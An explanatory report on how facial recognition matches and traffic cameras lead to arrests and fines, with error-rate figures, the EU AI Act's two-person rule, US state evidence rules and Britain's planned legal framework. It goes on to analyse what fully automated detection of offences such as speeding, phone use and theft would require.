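# Human Review of Facial Recognition Matches and the Prohibition on Fully Automated Offence Detection and Fines

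## How a camera image leads to an arrest or a fine

Police forces, shops and traffic authorities use cameras and software to suggest who someone is or whether they have broken a rule. The software makes mistakes, so many laws and internal policies require a person, the reviewer, to check its output and approve any action before an officer arrests anyone or an authority sends a fine. This is usually called human-in-the-loop. Some rules go further and forbid a machine to both detect an offence and issue the penalty without human review.

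Both kinds of rule rely on the reviewer to notice when the machine is wrong. How likely the reviewer is to notice depends on what appears on the screen and how often the machine is wrong, and both differ between face searches and speed cameras.

### From a face to an arrest

Facial recognition software measures how alike two faces are. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, the software finds a face in an image, converts its features into a long list of numbers called a template, and compares that template with others in a database to produce a similarity score for each pair. Developers train the software to produce nearly the same numbers for two photographs of one person and numbers further apart for photographs of different people. Photographs of different people can still produce similar numbers if the people look alike or the images are blurred.

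The user then sets a threshold, the score above which the system reports a possible match. Some British police systems use 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to POST. A score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance that the two faces belong to the same person. Each product has its own scale, and other systems in police testing use thresholds of 0.9 or 55.

Unlocking a phone involves a one-to-one comparison, in which the software checks one face against one stored image. Police mostly run one-to-many searches, which compare one face with a whole database, and every extra face in the database is another chance for a stranger to score above the threshold. The Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) describes three ways in which forces in England and Wales do this:

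- **Live.** A camera on a van or lamppost scans passers-by against a watchlist of people whom the police or courts want to find. If a face scores above the threshold, the system sends an alert with two images, the passer-by and the watchlist photograph, to officers nearby. They compare the images and decide whether to approach. The system deletes the biometric data of everyone else.
- **Retrospective.** After a crime, investigators send a still from CCTV, a doorbell or a phone to a trained operator, who searches the custody photographs in the Police National Database. The search returns a candidate list, the most similar faces in order of score. The operator decides whether any of them is a match and passes it to an investigating officer for further checks.
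- **Phone-based.** An officer photographs someone who cannot or will not give a name, and an app searches for that face on the spot.

*A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, distinguishes between a live alert, which may help to locate someone for whom a warrant already exists, and a retrospective search, which may produce the first suspect in a case. When there is a warrant, the officer mainly has to confirm that this is the right person. Without one, the resemblance is the only basis for suspicion until somebody finds corroboration, meaning evidence that links the person to the offence and does not come from the face match. A reviewer who looks at the same two photographs and agrees with the software has not provided corroboration.

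### What the threshold trades away

The police choose the threshold, which sets how closely two faces must resemble each other before the system reports a match. Raising it means the system wrongly flags fewer strangers but also misses more of the people the police are looking for, because a bad angle or an old custody photograph can lower the score of a true match.

In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, an independent British testing body, measured how the match threshold affects missed and false matches in the software behind the Police National Database. It ran 3,513 searches for people whose photographs were among some 180,000 reference images. With no threshold, the correct person ranked first in 3,510 searches, or 99.9%. With a threshold of 0.9, the figure fell to 91.9%, which is roughly 280 more misses. At that threshold, 3,914 searches for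 people who were not in the database produced no false matches, which are reports that link images of two different people. At 0.8, false matches occurred in 0.04% of such searches for White subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects.

A search with no threshold always returns a full list, even when the right person is not in the database. Every face on the list then belongs to somebody else, and the only safeguard left is a reviewer willing to reject them all. The 99.9% figure also comes from tests on mostly sharp, well-posed photographs, some of them selfies, and a CCTV still is usually worse. Investigators also have reasons to want longer lists. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces complained when a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

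In live use, the size of the watchlist matters as much as the threshold, because a watchlist ten times as large produces roughly ten times as many false alerts. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested a different product. At a threshold of 55, the system recognised 89% of the watchlisted people who walked past. It raised a false alert for about 1 in 5,700 other passers-by with 18,000 images on the watchlist, and for about 1 in 57,000 with 1,800 images. Both false alert rates are rough, because the laboratory scaled them down from a run with 180,000 images in which only three of its volunteers set off false alerts. At a threshold of 50, with the 18,000-image watchlist, the false alert rate for the worst-affected demographic group exceeded 1 in 1,000, the ceiling that the College of Policing suggests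 for most deployments.

South Wales Police had this problem at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, where they used a watchlist of half a million custody images. ZDNet's *Facial recognition system had 7 percent hit rate at 2017 Champions League* reports 173 correct alerts and 2,297 false ones. The force blamed poor source images and an old algorithm. The manufacturer, NEC, had separately told ZDNet that large watchlists produce many false positives. Algorithms have improved a great deal since, but a longer watchlist still makes it more likely that a passer-by will resemble someone on it.

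### From a number plate to a fine

A speed camera measures a vehicle's speed with radar, a laser beam, or a pair of sensors set a known distance apart in the road. At a junction, a sensor at the stop line detects a vehicle that crosses on red. If the measured speed exceeds the limit plus any margin the authority allows, the camera stores photographs with the time, place and speed. Software reads the number plate and looks up the owner's name and address in the vehicle register. In many systems, a reviewer then checks whether the software read the plate correctly, whether the make and colour match the register, and whether the reading could belong to another vehicle in the frame. If the reviewer is satisfied, the authority sends the owner a citation, the formal notice that alleges the offence and demands the penalty. The owner can pay it or contest it.

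The plate identifies the vehicle but not the driver. Some places fine the registered owner regardless of who was driving, a rule called owner liability. Others require the owner to name the driver.

Each step can introduce a different error. A badly calibrated sensor can record an offence that never happened. A misread character or a cloned plate can send the fine for a real offence to the wrong address, and an out-of-date register can lead to a fine for someone who has already sold the car. Reviewers are well placed to catch a misread plate because they can see the photograph. They will rarely notice a calibration fault, although they can roughly check the speed from two timed frames taken over road markings.

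### Joining the two

The same chain could reach pedestrians if a face replaced the number plate and an identity database replaced the vehicle register. For example, software could use camera footage of a crossing to find that somebody has stepped out against the signal. This is automated offence detection, which means a machine's finding, from sensor or video data, that someone has broken a legal rule. The software then crops the face, runs a one-to-many search, takes the top candidate, looks up the address and sends the citation, possibly before anyone has looked at the image.

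A system like this can be wrong about the offence or about the person's name, and a citation is sound only if both are right. To name anyone who crosses, the system would also need a database covering most of the population, and larger databases contain more lookalikes. NEC's Chris de Silva told ZDNet around the time of the Cardiff trial that nobody could realistically put a population into a database and run real-time surveillance on it. He was judging older software, so this may not always hold.

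Speeding fines do not require a face search. A sensor detects the offence, the number plate identifies the owner, and where owner liability applies, nobody has to establish who was driving. An authority could fully automate these fines just by removing the human reviewer. The citation would then be a solely automated decision, meaning one that has legal or similarly serious effects and involves no meaningful human input. Laws on such decisions vary by jurisdiction.

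### Wrong out of how many?

Western Australia's police reported an error rate for their live facial recognition trial that was accurate but easy to misread. They used the cameras 100 times at 43 locations between 22 June and 31 October 2026. After three months, the system had scanned 905,117 faces and raised 209 alerts, eight of them wrong, according to Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia*. The police reported the errors as about 0.0009% of faces scanned, but they were 3.8% of alerts. Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* page lists final figures of 1,380,882 faces, 292 alerts and nine errors.

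The same gap appears in Britain. POST records that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true, and puts the rate of false positives at 0.0003%. That rate divides the ten false alerts by the 3.1 million faces scanned, a total that appears in a news report on the AI Incident Database. As a share of alerts, the false ones were 0.5%. At London railway stations, British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to a newspaper report relayed by Big Brother Watch in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

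| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Wrong, as share of faces | Wrong, as share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, first three months | 905,117 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% |
| Western Australia, whole trial | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | about 3.1 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| British Transport Police pilot | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

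The Metropolitan Police and the British Transport Police had equally good results when false alerts were counted as a share of all faces scanned. But nearly all of one system's alerts were correct, while the other's only alert was wrong. The share of faces falsely flagged gives the chance that a passer-by will be flagged by mistake. An officer judging whether a particular match is wrong needs the share of alerts that are false.

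The second figure depends on the crowd as well as on the software. If *u* people who are not on the watchlist and *w* people who are on it walk past a camera with a false alert rate *f* and a recognition rate *t*, the wrong share of alerts is *fu* / (*fu* + *tw*). At the laboratory's 2026 rates for the larger watchlist (*f* = 1 in 5,700 and *t* = 89%), 57,000 unlisted people produce ten false alerts. If 100 watchlisted people also walk past, the system raises 89 correct alerts, and about 10% of all alerts are wrong. With the same software performance, the wrong share rises to more than half if only ten watchlisted people walk past, and to 100% if none do.

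Neither figure counts misses. The police know how many alerts they had but not how many people on the list walked past unrecognised.

Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026) reports the argument of Bill Rowlings, of Civil Liberties Australia, that the true error rate will be known only once the courts have heard the cases of the 122 people arrested. If half escaped conviction, he said, the error rate would be 50%. This seems to conflate acquittals with false matches, since a court may acquit someone whom the camera recognised correctly. His figure would still help show whether the arrests were justified, which is also worth knowing. The Eurasia Review article suggests that police publish false alerts as a share of scans and of all alerts, the interventions that followed, and any serious errors discovered later.

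### Four jobs for a human

"Human review" can mean at least four jobs, and the Western Australian trial provided for some version of each.

The reviewer may approve each case. Western Australia Police Force's *Equality Impact Assessment* (2026) requires both a trained operator and an officer on the street to confirm an alert before anyone acts on it. Shops use similar rules. For example, Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket co-operative, required two trained staff to confirm each match in its 2024 trial. Only this kind of review can stop a particular error before it affects anyone, and it does not always do so. Infobae reports that Western Australia's police commissioner, Col Blanch, said none of the nine wrong alerts led to an arrest and officers spoke to the person each time. On that account, the image check stopped none of the nine and questioning cleared the people, though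 the count may leave out alerts that officers dismissed on screen. In London, officers discarded four of the ten false alerts before approaching anyone.

A supervisor monitors the system as a whole and can stop it. Operators in Perth were required to halt a deployment if performance degraded. This works well against errors caused by a badly placed camera or a wrong setting, but does little to prevent a single false match with a convincing lookalike.

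Auditors later check a sample of past cases, or all the known errors. The Western Australian force planned to examine false alerts and demographic patterns after each deployment. An audit that includes cases nobody complained about can expose a fault that individual reviewers keep missing, though too late for the people already affected.

Finally, someone may hear an appeal. Western Australia Police Force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) states that the system makes no automated decisions and that people who believe it has harmed them can complain and seek a review. For a traffic fine, the equivalent is an objection to the authority or a court hearing. Appeals correct only the errors that people contest, and the person affected by the error has to do that work.

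People who disagree about the rules mostly disagree about which of these jobs is indispensable. There are four main views:

- A person must confirm every face match before anyone acts on it, because a trained reviewer and an officer's questions will stop most false matches short of an arrest.
- No machine may both detect an offence and issue the penalty, however accurate it is, because a person should answer for the decision to punish.
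- A machine may fine people by itself for simple, measurable offences such as speeding, provided that anyone who objects can get a prompt decision from a human.
- Human review does not protect people, because reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking, and protection has to come from corroboration or from not using the technology.

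## The view that a person must confirm every face match before action

The Home Office, senior British police officers and the EU's legislators all believe that software may suggest who someone is but that a person must decide what to do about it. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the Police National Database says that in current practice "no decisions are made by the algorithm". The police treat a search result as intelligence, a lead that investigators must try to corroborate before they act on it.

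Neil Basu, a former head of Counter Terrorism Policing, defended the practice when the Home Office began consulting on a new facial recognition law in December 2025. He said "every use has a police officer safety net" to check the identification and prevent miscarriages of justice. In the preamble to the 2024 AI Act, EU legislators similarly justified an extra check on face matches by citing "the significant consequences for persons in the case of an incorrect match".

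British police run about 25,000 facial recognition searches a month against roughly 19 million custody photographs, far too many to compare by eye. The strongest argument for having a person confirm every match is that checking a result takes little time, while a wrongful arrest can put someone in a cell overnight. Even a reviewer who catches only some of the mistakes seems worth having. It is less clear that review should be the main safeguard, and the arguments for review differ in how far they support that.

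### Four arguments for a human decision

The simplest argument is that a similarity score is not an identification. Police need grounds to suspect a particular person of an offence before arresting them, and a high score may come from a lookalike, so they should not arrest someone on a score alone.

But comparing the same two photographs again does not corroborate the match, and a stranger who looks similar enough to fool the software may well fool the reviewer too. The argument therefore supports requiring corroboration at least as strongly as requiring review. The Home Office can fairly reply that its procedure includes both, provided that investigators do look for corroboration. The problem is smaller with live facial recognition, because the officer meets the person and can ask for a name and documents.

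People can also use context that the software lacks, since it compares only faces. An investigator can find out, for example, that the candidate was in prison on the night of the burglary or is a foot shorter than the burglar. Such facts can rule out a false match even when the faces look alike, but only if they are available and the reviewer checks them.

Both conditions can fail. An operator working through a candidate list may see little beyond the images, and an officer beside a live camera has only a short time before the person walks away. Context can also mislead. If a still shows a shoplifter and the top candidate has three convictions for shoplifting, the match feels right. But a custody database consists of people the police have detained before, so an innocent lookalike will quite often have a record that seems to fit. British procedure partly addresses this by separating the operator's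 comparison of faces from the investigating officer's inquiries. The context argument is really an argument for those inquiries, which are ordinary detective work and take much longer than a glance at two photographs.

A third argument is that somebody should have to answer for an arrest, because it is an exercise of state power. Nobody can discipline or cross-examine software, so a person with the authority to refuse should make the decision. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of these technologies in England and Wales, makes a similar argument in *Home Office Consultation*. He wants the law to state that human operatives retain "substantive oversight" and are "explicitly accountable". Otherwise, he warns, policing could be reduced to carrying out whatever an algorithm outputs.

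In the same paragraph, Webster accepts that the human may come to rely on the technology without questioning it. Making someone responsible for checking matches does not ensure that they will spot errors. Accountability does not strictly require a reviewer either, since the law could hold a chief constable responsible for every arrest that follows a match, whether or not anyone checked it. Operators may also take all the blame for mistakes that other people made more likely, because they do not choose the algorithm or the threshold. If a force lowers the threshold, for example, it produces more false matches that an operator could wrongly confirm. The argument is strongest when the people who set the threshold are accountable too.

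People need to know the reasons for a decision in order to contest it. Someone who learns only that they scored 0.83 has no reasoning to dispute. A reviewer can write down which features matched, which did not, and what else linked the person to the offence. The AI Act's preamble makes the related point that opaque systems in law enforcement can hamper the right to a fair trial and the rights of the defence.

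A written reason is useful only if the reviewer has thought carefully about the match, though, and "the faces appear to match" adds little to the score. People also cannot contest a search they never hear about. Washington State requires police to tell defendants before trial that they used facial recognition. Disclosure could also include the searched image and the whole candidate list, so that a defence lawyer could see, for example, that three other people had scored higher than the client. Such disclosure helps whether or not anyone reviewed the match, although a reviewer who expects a lawyer to read the file may take more care.

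### What the police asked reviewers to do in Britain

The Police National Database shows what can happen when an authority relies on human checks to deal with errors that it knows its software makes more often for some groups than for others. All 43 police forces in England and Wales use the database, as do the police in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Its face search uses an algorithm made by Cognitec.

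Press reports of the National Physical Laboratory's tests also gave a false match rate of 4.0% for Asian people at the 0.8 threshold, much closer to the rate for Black people than to the rate for White people. The average for Black people was 5.5%, but the laboratory found a rate of 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. All these rates cover only searches for people who were not in the test database, so the 5.5% average does not mean that the software misidentifies 5.5% of all Black people searched for.

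The table shows what the rates would mean for reviewers over 1,000 such searches in each group. The last column assumes, for illustration, that reviewers catch the error in nine in ten of the searches that return a false match.

| People searched for | False match rate at 0.8 | Searches with a false match, per 1,000 | Still wrong if reviewers clear up 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0.4 | 0.04 |
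| Asian | 4.0% | 40 | 4 |
| Black | 5.5% | 55 | 5.5 |

On these assumptions, review removes most of the errors, but searches for Black people remain about 137 times as likely to end in an error as searches for White people. Reviewers would have to catch more than 99% of the errors for Black people to bring their error rate down to the one White people face before any review. Human checks could close the gap only if reviewers were far better at rejecting false matches of Black people than of White people, and there is no obvious reason to expect that.

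Real searches probably produce more false matches than the test did, because the custody collection is about a hundred times larger than the laboratory's. How much difference this makes depends on whose photographs are in the collection and how poor the searched images are.

The police could also reduce the errors by raising the threshold, and they briefly did so. After learning of the laboratory's findings in 2024, police chiefs ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. They lowered it again in November 2024 after forces complained about losing leads. Wilding and Boffey found that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches returning a potential match from 56% to 14%.

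Investigators understandably objected to losing three-quarters of the results, but the figure does not show how many of those results were correct. In the laboratory's test, even a threshold of 0.9 lost only about 8% of the true matches. So either the higher threshold removes far more true matches from real crime images than from test photographs, or many of the lost results were of the wrong person, or both. The police could have followed up a sample of the lost results to estimate whether the threshold was mainly discarding correct matches or removing false ones that reviewers would otherwise have had to reject.

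The Home Office presents the episode differently. Its summary of the tests omits rates by ethnicity and the change of threshold. It reports that, at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database, which implies a threshold below 0.9. It adds that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software is more likely to return wrong results for some groups. The remedy is that a trained user and an investigating officer must each look at every potential match, and the police have reissued their training and guidance to remind users of this.

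The department claims that these manual safeguards reduce the risk of the police investigating the wrong person, which is very likely true. It also claims that they protect the public from the bias that the laboratory found. That is a much stronger claim, and the summary includes no figures on how often operators reject a false match, for any group. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine the matter, so it evidently did not consider the question settled.

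The Home Office has also bought replacement software, made by Idemia. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports the laboratory's finding that this software could run at settings with high accuracy and no significant variation between demographic groups. Forces can start to adopt it in 2027, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Changing the software addresses the bias more directly than guidance does, because it removes false matches before a reviewer sees them. The department still promises that trained operators will make their own decisions with the new system, so it does not treat human review only as a remedy for a bad algorithm.

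### The two-person rule in the EU

The AI Act goes further than British practice by writing human confirmation of face matches into law. The three relevant provisions concern "remote biometric identification", which means identifying people by comparing their faces or other features with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement.

Article 5(3) covers police use of live facial recognition in public places. The Act bans this except for a few purposes, such as finding missing people, preventing an imminent threat to life and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. For each use, the police need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority whose decision is binding. In an urgent case they may start without it, but must apply within 24 hours and stop if authorisation is refused. The article also forbids any decision that has an adverse legal effect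 on a person and is based solely on the system's output. It has applied since 2 February 2025.

Liberty, a British civil liberties group, wants the UK to copy the authorisation rule. The rule would be a useful safeguard, but it serves a different purpose from the review of matches. A judge who authorises a deployment decides whether the cameras may run at all, and cannot know which alerts will be false.

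Article 14(5) contains the strictest rule on matches. Nobody using such a system may act or make a decision based on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule covers live and retrospective searches by both businesses and public bodies.

The two-person requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The text does not specify that one reviewer must then replace the two. A member state could therefore exempt its police while a supermarket remained bound by the rule, assuming that data protection law let the supermarket scan faces at all. This is hard to reconcile with the reason legislators gave for the rule, since a false match usually has worse consequences at a police station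 than at a shop. The best defence of the exception is that an officer who gets a live alert for a suspected terrorist may have no time to find a second reviewer.

The requirement that two people verify a match "separately" may also be weaker than it sounds. According to the preamble, one of the two reviewers may be the person operating the system, and it can be enough for the system to log each verification automatically. The preamble does not require the second reviewer to work without knowing what the first one decided. Two people could probably comply by looking at the same screen one after the other, even if the second is inclined to trust the first.

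Article 26(10) covers retrospective searches in criminal investigations. To search for a particular suspect or convicted person, police must get authorisation from a court or a binding administrative authority beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need authorisation to initially identify a potential suspect based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. That exemption covers the most common British use, in which investigators have a CCTV still but no name. Here too, police may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the output.

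Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply to these systems. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties on high-risk AI, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date for remote biometric identification is 2 December 2027. Until then, the Act's only rule on human decisions about face matches is the one for live police use.

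The ban on decisions based "solely" on a match also leaves unclear how much a person must contribute. A detective who glances at a result and signs the paperwork has contributed something, but perhaps not enough. More general rules on automated decisions have the same problem. Article 14(5) is more demanding because it specifies what reviewers must do and what qualifies them to do it.

### American states ask for more evidence

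In the United States, most of the rules come from the states, and many of those rules regulate what a match can prove. The usual test is probable cause, the level of suspicion police need for an arrest or a search warrant.

| State and year of law | Rule on a face match |
|---|---|
| Washington, 2020 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects need "meaningful human review"; a match cannot be the sole basis for probable cause |
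| Maine, 2021 | A match without other evidence does not establish probable cause for an arrest, search or seizure |
| Alabama, 2022 | A match cannot be the sole basis for an arrest or for probable cause |
| Colorado, 2022 | Both of Washington's rules, in similar terms |
| Virginia, 2022 | Police may not use a match in an affidavit to establish probable cause for a warrant; a defendant may use one to show innocence |
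| Maryland, 2024 | A match cannot be the sole basis for probable cause or a positive identification; police need additional evidence that they obtained independently |

Washington's definition of meaningful human review is fairly good. It requires reviewers to have training and the authority to alter the decision. That excludes a clerk who can only press "confirm", though it does not require the reviewer to look at anything beyond the two images.

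The evidence rules exist for cases where a trained reviewer agrees with the software and the police have no other evidence. The police have then complied with a duty of review, but they still cannot make the arrest. The argument that a score is not an identification fits these rules better than it fits a review duty, because the rules address the weakness of resemblance as evidence, whether a person or software judges it.

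Evidence rules can also fail when the second piece of evidence largely repeats the first. Suppose the police put the top candidate's photograph in a line-up and the witness picks it. The match is no longer the sole basis for the arrest, but the software chose the candidate because he looks like the person in the crime footage, and the witness may have picked him for the same reason. Maryland's requirement of independently obtained evidence guards against this better than the word "sole", depending on how courts interpret it. Detroit's police accepted a specific limit on such line-ups in a legal settlement.

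Virginia has the strictest rule on warrants. The rule stops a judge from giving too much weight to a match, but it also means the judge may approve a warrant without learning that the case began with a face search. A judge who knew this could ask what else the police had found. Virginia also requires the state police to have a model policy under which a second examiner confirms initial findings.

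### Britain's planned law

Britain has no statute specifically on police facial recognition. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) describes the current legal basis as common law powers, a patchwork of equality, human rights and data protection law, and police guidance. It says that someone in Croydon who wanted to know the rules for the cameras on their high street would have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document and the local force's policies. General data protection law limits decisions that a machine takes alone, but the practice of having an operator and an investigating officer each check a match comes from police procedure.

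The consultation had 17 questions, none about whether a person should have to confirm a match. Several covered a different kind of human approval, such as which uses need permission from a senior officer or an independent body. The Home Office may have left the question out only because it took human review for granted. Webster still raised the issue in a response to the consultation.

The government published its reply on 4 November 2026. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), it commits itself to a statutory framework with "specific powers and obligations" for those who use the technology, and to an independent oversight body that can monitor compliance and enforce standards. The proposals set out in its introduction do not include a duty for a person to confirm a match. Nor do the measures in the Home Office's announcement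 of the same day, which are more detailed:

- Law enforcement bodies may use only technology that has passed rigorous independent tests for bias by age, gender and race.
- Police use must be proportionate and led by intelligence, so that officers deploy cameras where they believe wanted people could be.
- The government will write a legal code of practice for the police, in consultation with the new watchdog, and a separate code for businesses such as shops.
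- In extreme cases, the watchdog can seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology.

The announcement mentions a human decision only in a quotation from Basu, who looks forward to "a real police officer making the final decision a human one". He was welcoming the plans from outside government, so his words do not commit ministers. The minister responsible, Sarah Jones, has spoken more about what the technology should be used for. TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* quotes her as saying she would not expect the police to use live facial recognition to find her over an unpaid parking fine. Limits on use reduce the number of people a false match could affect, but they do not protect someone who looks like a wanted robber.

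As of mid-November 2026, human review of a face match is not a specific legal duty in Britain, and the government's headline proposals would not make it one, though that could change. In May, Sarah Jones said in *Police* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, that the framework would form part of the Police Reform Bill. The bill had not reached Parliament by 17 November, when the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, Webster, published *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He welcomed the plans but asked which accountability and oversight mechanisms would go into the Act and which into the code of practice.

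A review duty could go in either the Act or a code of practice. Big Brother Watch objects that codes of practice "offer little legal accountability if breached". The threat of an injunction partly answers this, since a force that persistently ignored the code could lose the technology. But an injunction is a remedy for extreme cases and would not help one person whom officers had arrested after skipping a check. Codes are also easier to update than statutes, and Webster himself wants details about particular technologies kept out of primary legislation. His proposal suggests a sensible division in which the Act would state that a person must decide and must answer for the decision, and the code would set out how many reviewers are needed and what they must check.

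Such a duty would add little work for the police in retrospective searches, where their procedure already requires two people to look at every match. It would give someone the police wrongly arrested a legal rule to rely on if one of those checks never happened.

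## What fully automated detection of offences would involve

A face match only suggests who somebody is. To fine people without human help, a machine would also have to establish that they broke a rule and decide that they should be fined. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) divides this process into surveillance, analysis and action. Its analysis stage covers everything from identifying a suspect to the verdict and sentence, so this section uses a finer division into six steps.

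| Step | What the machine must do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Observe the event | Record what happened, where and when | It misses the event, measures it wrongly or records only part of it |
| Apply the legal definition | Compare the record with each element of the offence | It applies the wrong rule, or flags something that only looks like the offence |
| Attribute it to a person | Link a plate or a face to a name | It names a stranger, or the owner of a car that somebody else drove |
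| Consider exceptions and excuses | Find out whether the person was exempt or had a good reason | The relevant facts are not in the recording |
| Decide whether to proceed | Choose between a penalty, a warning and no action | It follows a policy that nobody wrote with this case in mind |
| Issue and serve the notice | Send the citation to the right address and start the deadline | The notice goes to an old address and the deadline passes unseen |

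If a machine got each of the six steps right 99% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would make at least one error in about 6% of cases. Real systems do far better than 99% at some steps and much worse at others, depending mainly on the offence.

### Speeding, where the owner pays

Speeding is among the easiest offences to detect automatically, and the sensors are good. Traffic Technology Today reports that each of 750 roadside units in Abu Dhabi sends out 158 laser beams 15,000 times a second to map six lanes of traffic, and that software separates vehicles from cyclists and pedestrians to prevent false triggers.

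The legal definition is also simple. Speeding is usually a strict liability offence, so the authority need not prove that the driver knew about the speed or intended it. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, the act need only be voluntary. The software therefore compares the speed with the limit, but it needs the correct limit for that place and time, which may depend on roadworks, school hours or the type of vehicle.

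Owner liability removes the hardest part of attribution, which is identifying the driver. Where the driver is liable instead, a camera may need to take a second photograph. Police Chief Magazine describes systems that photograph both the driver and the rear plate. A person or software must then identify the driver from the photograph.

MAV Systems, a British camera manufacturer, estimates that 2–5% of vehicles on typical UK roads, and 25% in congestion charging zones, have "ghost plates", which look normal to the eye but which ordinary plate-reading cameras cannot read. MAV sells a product that detects such plates, so these estimates need independent confirmation. Ghost plates mostly let guilty drivers escape, rather than causing innocent owners to be fined as cloned plates can.

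Kapsch TrafficCom, an Austrian tolling company, combines several partial plate readings with the vehicle's shape and colour. This should identify more vehicles, but it makes the evidence harder to check, because verifying that several imperfect photographs show the same car takes more work than reading one plate.

The decision to proceed can also depend on a numerical threshold, such as the margin above the speed limit. Some authorities set a second, higher cutoff for a larger fine. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2020) used cutoffs of this kind to study the driving histories of more than a million cars. It found that receiving a ticket reduced speeding by a third and repeat offences by 70%, while a larger fine added little. This suggests that ticketing speeding drivers reliably, which machines are good at, matters more than the size of the fine.

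Most speeding fines therefore need no judgement about the individual driver. People have already made the judgements by choosing the limit, the margin and the list of exempt vehicles. The main exception is when a driver has an excuse that radar cannot detect, such as a passenger having a heart attack.

### A driver holding a phone

To detect a driver holding a phone, a camera above the road photographs the driver through the windscreen, and software trained on many such pictures estimates whether the image shows a phone in a hand. The software produces a score, but that score is a judgement about an image rather than a measurement like a radar speed reading. A dark wallet or a biscuit held at the right angle might also score highly.

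The legal definition of an offence can also make it harder to detect automatically. For example, the law may forbid a driver to hold a phone but allow one in a dashboard holder. The ACLU of Tennessee, in an article on the early Australian cameras, notes that the manufacturer, Acusensus, advertised settings that flag eating, drinking, smoking, adjusting the radio and using a device in a holder. A setting that flags legal behaviour may be useful for research but not for fines. The ACLU also doubts that software could distinguish a driver drinking beer from one drinking root beer, though a human looking at the same picture might struggle too.

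Exceptions are harder to check for handheld phone use than for speeding. In Britain, a driver may use a handheld phone to call 999 in a genuine emergency if it would be unsafe to stop. A photograph of that driver looks the same as one of somebody calling a friend. Phone records could distinguish the two, but automatically fetching them for every flagged driver would be much more intrusive surveillance than photographing the driver.

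Even a very accurate classifier would produce many errors at this scale. The cameras in New South Wales took 8.5 million photographs in one six-month period. If the software wrongly flagged one photograph in 1,000, it would send reviewers about 8,500 pictures of drivers who had done nothing wrong. Without reviewers, each of those pictures would result in a wrongful fine. The real error rate may be lower or higher, and the ACLU complained that no independent body had published one.

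### A theft or a fight on CCTV

Software can look for movements that often accompany a theft, such as a customer taking a bottle from a shelf, putting it in a coat and walking past the tills. In English law, theft means dishonestly taking somebody else's property with the intention of permanently depriving them of it. The video shows the taking, but it doesn't directly show dishonesty or intention, which are states of mind.

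The customer might have paid with an app, forgotten the bottle while dealing with a crying child, or noticed the mistake and turned back just outside the door. Payment records would help identify an app payment if the shop connected them to the camera system. For the other two possibilities, somebody needs to ask the customer what happened and decide whether to believe the answer. A machine could in principle infer intention from conduct, as courts often do, but courts first hear the accused person's explanation, which a system that decides from video alone would not consider.

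A fight poses the same problem, but it happens faster and involves more people. A camera might record a man punching someone in self-defence but miss the threat that came first, perhaps because it was spoken or happened out of view. Two friends might be play-fighting, or a security guard might be lawfully restraining someone. Software that counts punches cannot easily distinguish these cases from assault, and it would most readily flag whoever hit hardest on camera.

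Identifying the offender is also much less reliable than on the road, because the system would have to search for a face match instead of reading a number plate. In a crowded fight, it would have to keep track of which face belongs to which body when people fall over or block the view.

For these offences, then, automation could reasonably stop after the first step. Software could alert a guard that something may be happening, and the guard could watch the footage or walk over. This would still help, because few shops or councils have enough staff to watch every screen. A false alert would waste only a minute or two of the guard's time, provided the guard did not treat the alert as evidence of guilt.

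### Excuses that a sensor cannot record

The law excuses people for different reasons, and some are much easier to check automatically than others. Exemptions based on status are the easiest. If fire engines may cross on red, the system can check plates against a list, which the authority must keep up to date. If the exemption applies only when the crew is responding to an emergency, the system can also check the dispatch log.

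Exempting ordinary people in unusual situations is harder. The ACLU's *Extreme Traffic Enforcement* describes a driver who was waiting at a red light when an emergency vehicle came up behind him. He moved aside and forward into the junction to let it pass, the camera flashed, and a ticket arrived a week later. The sensor worked and the plate was right, and the only error was that the system didn't account for his reason for moving.

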